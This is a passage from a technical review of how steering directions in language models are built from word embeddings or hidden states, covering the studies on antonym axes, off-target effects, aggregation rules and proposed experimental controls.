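where each w is the centred vector of a rated word, y is its rating, and λ sets how strongly the result should stay close to the seed direction. Take (0, 1, −0.5, 0) as the seed direction, which is the earlier difference divided by 4, and add one rated word, "ugly", with a danger rating of 0. Its vector is (0, 0, −3, 0), so the seed direction gives it a score of 1.5. With λ = 1, the new direction is (0, 1, −0.05, 0), and its cosine with the concept rises from 0.89 to nearly 1. A single unpleasant but harmless word is enough to remove most of the sentiment.

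That result assumes that the vector of "ugly" contains no noise. If it also contained noise of length 6, the cosine would rise only to 0.91, because the correction would add some of that noise to the direction. In practice, the correction needs many rated words, preferably ones that separate the concept from its likely confounds. Words for unpleasant but harmless things and pleasant but dangerous ones are more useful than another twenty words for weapons. The words used for fitting can't also be used to test the result, so some rated words must be held out.

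## What the directions do when added to a language model

Scores along a direction can agree with human ratings even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its output. Steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations, tests whether the model uses it, and the off-target effects show what else the direction encodes.

### Antonym axes in language models' embedding tables

Kozlowski and colleagues built 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each axis they took ten antonym pairs, scaled every offset to length 1 and averaged the offsets. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on 40 scales, with about 24 ratings per word and scale. They left out twelve scales because they duplicated others, had ratings that varied too much or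 had too few antonym pairs. The results therefore apply to concepts with plenty of antonym pairs.

Across 301 words, the correlations between cosines and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker correlations. At this sample size, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.58, so these figures are more precise than those from the earlier 59-item survey. When Kozlowski and colleagues first whitened the vectors, giving them equal variance in every direction, the average correlation fell by about 20%.

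The axes also overlap. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey, so two axes tend to be close when people rate words similarly on both scales.

The true overlap may be larger, because noise in the seed words makes two axes look more perpendicular than they are. If ten pairs have offsets with an average cosine of 0.17, as in the soft–hard list, two separate lists of this kind for the same concept would give axes with a cosine of 0.67. If all axes were that noisy and their noise were independent, an observed cosine of 0.3 between two concepts' axes would correspond to about 0.45 without the noise.

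### Shifting a word's own vector

To test whether the overlap affects the output, Kozlowski and colleagues asked the models which of two antonyms they associated more with a word, for example whether "winter" was more "kind" or more "cruel". They compared the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair. Then they added one of the axes to the word's row in the embedding table, scaled to 0.35 times the row's length, and rescaled the row to its original length. In preliminary tests, shifts of this size had left the output coherent and the word's basic meaning intact.

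If the axis is perpendicular to the row, the shift turns the row by about 19 degrees, leaving it with a cosine of 0.94 with the original row and 0.33 with the axis. This is a strong intervention, since unrelated directions in 1,152 dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of only 0.024.

In one example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of axes, the off-target effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the added axis and the measured axis. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger models, but the relationship with the cosine was statistically significant in all three.

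Simple geometry would produce this pattern if the model measured each quality by a projection. Adding s units of a direction f changes the projection onto another direction g by s · cos(f, g). In the six-word example, adding the direction (0, 4, −2, 0), scaled to length 1, raises danger by 0.89 and lowers sentiment by 0.45. Steering a word towards danger with this direction would therefore also make it more unpleasant, with sentiment falling half as much as danger rises.

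The cosine between two estimated axes can have two causes, and this experiment doesn't separate them. The concepts may overlap in the model, or the seed lists may share a confound, such as word frequency if the words at one pole of each axis are more common than those at the other. Either would produce off-target effects in proportion to the cosine. Better seed words would reduce only the overlap caused by the confound.

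Another possible explanation for the effects is that the ten antonym pairs that define an axis also supply the answers for measuring it. Adding the beautiful–ugly axis to the vector for "winter" might mix in a little of the vector for "kind", and the model might then output "kind" without representing winter as any kinder. Using answer words that don't occur in any seed list would make this less likely.

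### Should overlapping concepts be separated?

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that forcing axes to be perpendicular can distort their meaning. People associate softness with kindness, so a model that represents the two as unrelated would lose an association it learned from language. They cite a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically. If the network learns that something is kind, it also tends to represent that thing as good, because the two representations overlap. On this view, the 20% drop after whitening comes from removing real associations.

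Kozlowski and colleagues tested a whitening method from Park and colleagues, who had the different aim of changing one concept while leaving others alone. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces off-target effects, which is a strong argument for using it in steering. Someone who wants a more dangerous story may not want a gloomier one, even if dangerous things are usually unpleasant. Two qualities can also be associated across many words without one being part of the other's meaning, just as a pillow can be very soft without being kind.

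The drop after whitening is weaker evidence for distortion than it seems. Whitening also enlarges directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise, so it could have lowered the correlations even if the overlap between concepts meant nothing. Projecting out a single overlapping axis, without rescaling the rest of the space, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Overlapping axes also have an advantage in predicting human ratings, because ratings of danger partly reflect sentiment. A direction can therefore predict ratings better but have more side effects when used for steering. The whitening comparison tested correlations with ratings but not steering, so this trade-off is still unmeasured. It seems reasonable to keep the overlap when predicting what people associate with a word, and to remove it when a particular side effect would be harmful.

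### The same kind of axis in hidden states

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B instead of the embedding table. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and the four prompts. They used a layer 30% of the way through the small model and one halfway through the large model. Each axis was the mean of ten antonym offsets, this time without scaling the offsets to length 1.

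This procedure also works for words that the tokeniser splits, so all 360 words could be kept for the 32 scales. The correlations with ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to just over 0.8, a higher maximum than in the Gemma tables. The two studies used different models, words and scales, so the use of hidden states may not fully explain the higher maximum.

The axes again shared much of their variation. The first three principal components of the 32 axis vectors explained more than 45% of the variance in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, whereas they would explain about 9% if the axes were perpendicular and equal in length. A danger axis in these models would therefore probably overlap substantially with axes such as good–bad.

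In the steering test, Kozlowski and Boutyline scaled each axis to 0.33 times the length of the hidden state and added it only where the rated word occurred in the prompt. The vector could not directly raise an answer's score, because the model had to carry the change from the rated word to the end of the prompt. Off-target effects again varied with the cosine between the axes, and Qwen3 models gave similar results.

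The 70-billion-parameter model was much harder to steer. Its intended effects were about ten times smaller, and its off-target effects were also far smaller. A small off-target effect is therefore evidence of specificity only if it is small relative to the intended effect.

Measuring effects in probabilities can also hide them. In Qwen3 1.7B, many off-target effects appeared close to zero because the model was already nearly certain of its answers. Measuring the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, removed the cluster near zero. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and the same increase would raise a probability from 50% to 67%.

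### One embedding difference added at a middle layer

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, got much worse results with a direction from an embedding table. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to continue a sentence with a target noun instead of a source noun, such as "bank" instead of "treasury". They subtracted the source word's row in the table, or the mean of several source words' rows, from the target word's row and added the result to the hidden state at layer 11.

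They used this vector as a baseline for their own method, which builds a vector from hidden states. A language model writes lists of clues for each word. For example, "money", "finance", "teller" and "account" point to "bank", while "money", "finance", "bonds" and "reserve" point to "treasury". The steering vector is the mean hidden state at the end of the target word's prompts minus the same mean for the source word. The shared clues keep the topic constant, much as matched antonyms do in a seed list.

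Wang and colleagues tested 15 target nouns with sentence openings that suggested the target word, a source word or something unrelated. GPT-4o rated the continuations from 0 (no shift towards the target) to 2 (a clear shift). The researchers also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. A large rise suggests that steering has damaged the text.

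| Vector | Source words | Target suggested: score / perplexity rise | Source suggested: score / perplexity rise | Unrelated: score / perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding rows | 1 | 0.43 / 2.17 | 0.21 / 1.71 | 0.24 / 1.42 |
| Hidden states | 1 | 1.28 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.08 |
| Embedding rows | 5 | 0.47 / 2.35 | 0.23 / 1.89 | 0.26 / 1.57 |
| Hidden states | 5 | 1.46 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.11 |

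With one source word, the embedding vector scored about a third as high as the hidden-state vector when the sentence suggested the target, and it raised perplexity more than ten times as much. It also wasn't specific, because it scored slightly higher for unrelated sentences than for those that suggested the source word, where it was supposed to cause a switch.

In one continuation, the embedding vector produced the wrong sense of "bank". The prompt stopped just before naming where the government had moved public reserves, and adding the vector made the model continue with the bank of a river. The embedding row for "bank" combines the financial and river senses, and subtracting the row for "treasury" leaves the river sense in place. The clues in the hidden-state method all concern money, so they select the financial sense.

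Using five source words instead of one hardly improved the embedding vector. If every row has noise variance σ², the difference between two rows has variance 2σ². Using five source words lowers this only to 1.2σ², because the target is still a single word. An axis with ten words at each pole would have variance 0.2σ². The baseline is therefore a poor substitute for the antonym axes of Kozlowski and colleagues.

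Averaging helped the hidden-state vectors more. Vectors from different source words to the same target had pairwise cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4. At an average of 0.35, a single vector has an expected cosine of 0.59 with the part they share, and the mean of five vectors has an expected cosine of 0.85. The mean scored 1.46, compared with 1.28 for a single vector.

Wang and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for the hidden-state vector and used the same settings for the embedding vector. This puts the embedding vector at a disadvantage, although they report that tuning it separately gave poor results at every setting, with no clear optimum. They tested only 15 nouns and compared two sources of vectors, not different ways of combining rows from the same embedding table.

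Smaller, preliminary experiments used the clue method to steer behaviour. Seed words such as "comply", "explain" and "roleplay" on one side and "refusal" on the other gave a vector that raised the refusal score for harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66. A standard vector built from multiple-choice questions raised it to 1.36 and caused more unwanted refusals. Seed words can therefore be a useful starting point even if their embedding rows are not, but using them this way requires prompts.

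### Why the injection layer may matter

Kozlowski and colleagues obtained predictable effects by adding a direction in the embedding table, while Wang and colleagues mostly damaged the text. Where they added the direction may explain much of the difference. A model's first layer is trained on embedding rows, so a moderately shifted row still resembles its usual input. By layer 11, the model has transformed the original vector and mixed in information from other words. The direction that represented "bank" in the table may no longer represent it there, and adding a vector unlike the layer's usual input could disrupt the text without conveying the concept.

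This is an inference, since neither study added the same embedding direction at both places. The separate tuning by Wang and colleagues also counts against it, because if they tried the first few layers too, adding the direction earlier wasn't enough to make it work. The studies also differ in other ways. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged twenty words per axis, shifted only the word in question, and asked the model to choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues used two to six words and needed the model to produce a particular noun in free text, which is harder.

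The model family is a less likely explanation, because Kozlowski and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3. One could test the inference by adding the same antonym axis to a word's embedding row and, in separate runs, to that word's hidden state at later layers. If the intended effect fell and the damage grew with depth, the injection layer would be the cause.

### How similar steering vectors are to table rows

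Work on reasoning models supports the idea that early and middle layers need different directions. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered behaviours such as backtracking (abandoning one approach to a problem and trying another) in smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They computed a direction at every layer by subtracting the average hidden state over all their examples from the average over passages that showed the behaviour.

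They excluded early layers whose vectors correlated too strongly with token embeddings, reasoning that such layers mainly represent particular tokens. From the rest, they chose the layers where adding the vector had the largest estimated effect on the next token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours. A direction close to the embedding rows may represent words associated with a behaviour more than the behaviour itself. That is a problem for steering how a model reasons, but much less of a problem for changing what it associates with a single word.

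At the output end of the model, a steering vector can resemble unembedding rows. Ignoring normalisation, adding αd to the final hidden state changes the score of a token with unembedding row u by α(u · d). If d is the mean unembedding row of danger words minus that of safe words, adding it directly raises the scores of words such as "deadly". The output then contains more danger words, even if nothing earlier in the model has changed.

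In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a steering vector's effect comes from this shortcut. They studied models that choose among tools, such as a weather service or a calculator, by writing the tool's name. They averaged the hidden states of two or three example requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's. Adding these vectors at the last layer switched the choice to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on the model.

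Wu and colleagues then compared these hidden-state vectors with directions built from the unembedding rows of the tool names, scaled to the same length, at different layers of three models. The unembedding directions worked at least as well near the last layer, but the hidden-state vectors switched more pairs in the middle layers. They also projected all the tools' unembedding directions out of the vectors and rescaled what was left. The resulting vectors preserved 92 to 100% of the switches at the middle layers where the hidden-state vectors had the greatest advantage, but switched at most 2 of the 210 pairs at the last layer.

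The part of a vector that resembles unembedding rows therefore produces nearly all of the vector's effect at the end of the network but little of it in the middle. The same test would suit a danger direction from a tied embedding table, since such a table is largely an output table. If the effect disappeared after projecting out the rows of the danger words, steering would only be making those words more probable.

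### Mean against principal component

Studies that compare rules for combining examples into a steering direction have used hidden states, usually from many more examples than a seed list contains. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four rules on seven behaviours of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, including refusal and wealth seeking. The hidden states came from layer 13, for pairs of answers in which one showed the behaviour and the other did not. The four directions were the mean difference, the leading principal component of the differences, the leading principal component of all the states, and the weights of a linear classifier.

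Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *AXBENCH*, using 500 concepts and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated how well each steered answer expressed the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. They combined the three ratings into one score from 0 to 2 that drops sharply if any rating is low. They also measured how well each direction detects its concept, using the probability that a text with the concept scores higher along the direction than a text without it.

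| Rule | Im and Li: probability of the intended answer | Wu and colleagues: steering score | Wu and colleagues: detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Leading component of differences | 53% | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Leading component of states | 53% | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear classifier | 56% | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The percentages are averages over the seven behaviours. The mean difference beat both components on every behaviour, in multiple-choice questions and in free answers. The classifier did better than the mean difference in free answers for three of the seven.

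Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the negative states brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This is a general property of means. It doesn't guarantee the best output, because a model's output may be very sensitive to changes in some directions and unaffected by changes in others.

The result for principal components is limited by how the components were computed. Im and Li note that identical differences would have no variance and thus no leading component. That is true only if one first subtracts the mean difference, which removes what the pairs have in common. *AXBENCH* likewise subtracts the mean of the positive states before computing their leading component. When it computes a component from differences, it pairs states at random, so some differences are between two texts with the concept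 or two without it.

These studies are therefore good evidence against centred principal components and those computed from badly chosen pairs. They don't test the principal component of uncentred antonym offsets, which is often nearly the same as the mean. When it is, the two should steer the model in nearly the same way.

Vector length may account for part of the gap between the mean difference and the principal components in the study by Im and Li. They scaled the components to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length, and multiplied each vector by at most 3 in the multiple-choice test. If the mean difference was much longer than 1, the components could not have acted as strongly. In *AXBENCH*, which scaled the directions to length 1 and tuned the strength for each concept, the mean still scored about 1.9 times as high as the component of differences and 2.3 times as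 high as the component of states.

The classifier recognised concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, so detection can't replace a steering test. A classifier only has to separate the two groups, and it can do that using a feature that has little influence on what the model writes.

Even the mean difference performed poorly on *AXBENCH* compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894, almost four times as much. Im and Li also found that on questions where the intended answer was already the model's most likely answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector moves states that lack the behaviour towards states that have it, so it may overshoot when the behaviour is already present.

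### Measures that predict reliable steering

Steering with a mean difference works well for some behaviours and badly for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for geometric reasons in 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative states were well separated along the mean difference.

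The first measure resembles PairDir, the mean cosine between antonym offsets, so the same check may be useful for seed words. However, Braun compared each difference with a mean that included it, which inflates the cosine for short lists. Ten unrelated offsets would have an average cosine of about 0.32 with their own mean. If the ten offsets had an average cosine of 0.17 with each other, their average cosine with the mean would be about 0.50.

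One way to test the second measure is to project danger words and safe words from outside the seed lists onto the axis. If the two groups overlap heavily, steering is less likely to be reliable. Braun's results make it plausible that both checks work for embedding directions but don't establish it, because all his vectors came from hidden states.

Braun also found that different types of prompt gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions steered about equally well. Two danger axes with a low cosine may therefore both work. They may share the component that changes the output and differ in components that hardly affect it.

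### A fair test of aggregation rules

None of these studies compares how well directions built with different aggregation rules steer a model when they all come from one embedding table. The method of Kozlowski and colleagues could be adapted to do this by building several directions from the same seed words, such as the mean of the offsets, their uncentred leading component and a version with sentiment projected out. Each direction would then be added to the same embedding rows to compare the intended and off-target effects.

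All the directions need the same length to be compared fairly. The mean of ten offsets of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.17 has length 0.50, whereas a principal component has length 1. Without rescaling, adding the component would shift the model's activations twice as far as adding the mean. One also has to choose the component's sign from the seed words, not from the steering results.

Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much any shift of that size changes the answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran this control, and random vectors switched at most 3 of their 210 pairs. For an embedding table, the difference between the means of two random word lists is a stricter control than random numbers because it has the typical structure of word vectors. The random words should match the seeds in frequency and part of speech.

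Shuffling the seeds provides another control. Changing which words are paired tests only rules that depend on pairing, so it is better to swap the two words within five of ten pairs. If the pairs differ equally in danger, the danger cancels in the mean while all the words stay in use. There are 126 ways to do this, not counting reversals of the whole axis. Swapping has no effect on a principal component, so one has to build new pairs by mixing words from both poles.

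The seeds should not include the answer words in the prompts, and the strength of the shift should be chosen using words that are not in the final test. Off-target effects should be compared at strengths that produce the same intended effect, measured in log-odds, because otherwise a rule that hardly steers the model would look the most specific.

It helps to compute the cosines between the directions before running the experiment. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.999 differ by a vector of length 0.04, too little to expect a measurable difference in steering. At a cosine of 0.88, the difference has length 0.49, which is large enough to make a comparison worthwhile. The test also needs many concepts, because a rule could do best on the concept of danger only because it suits those particular seed words.
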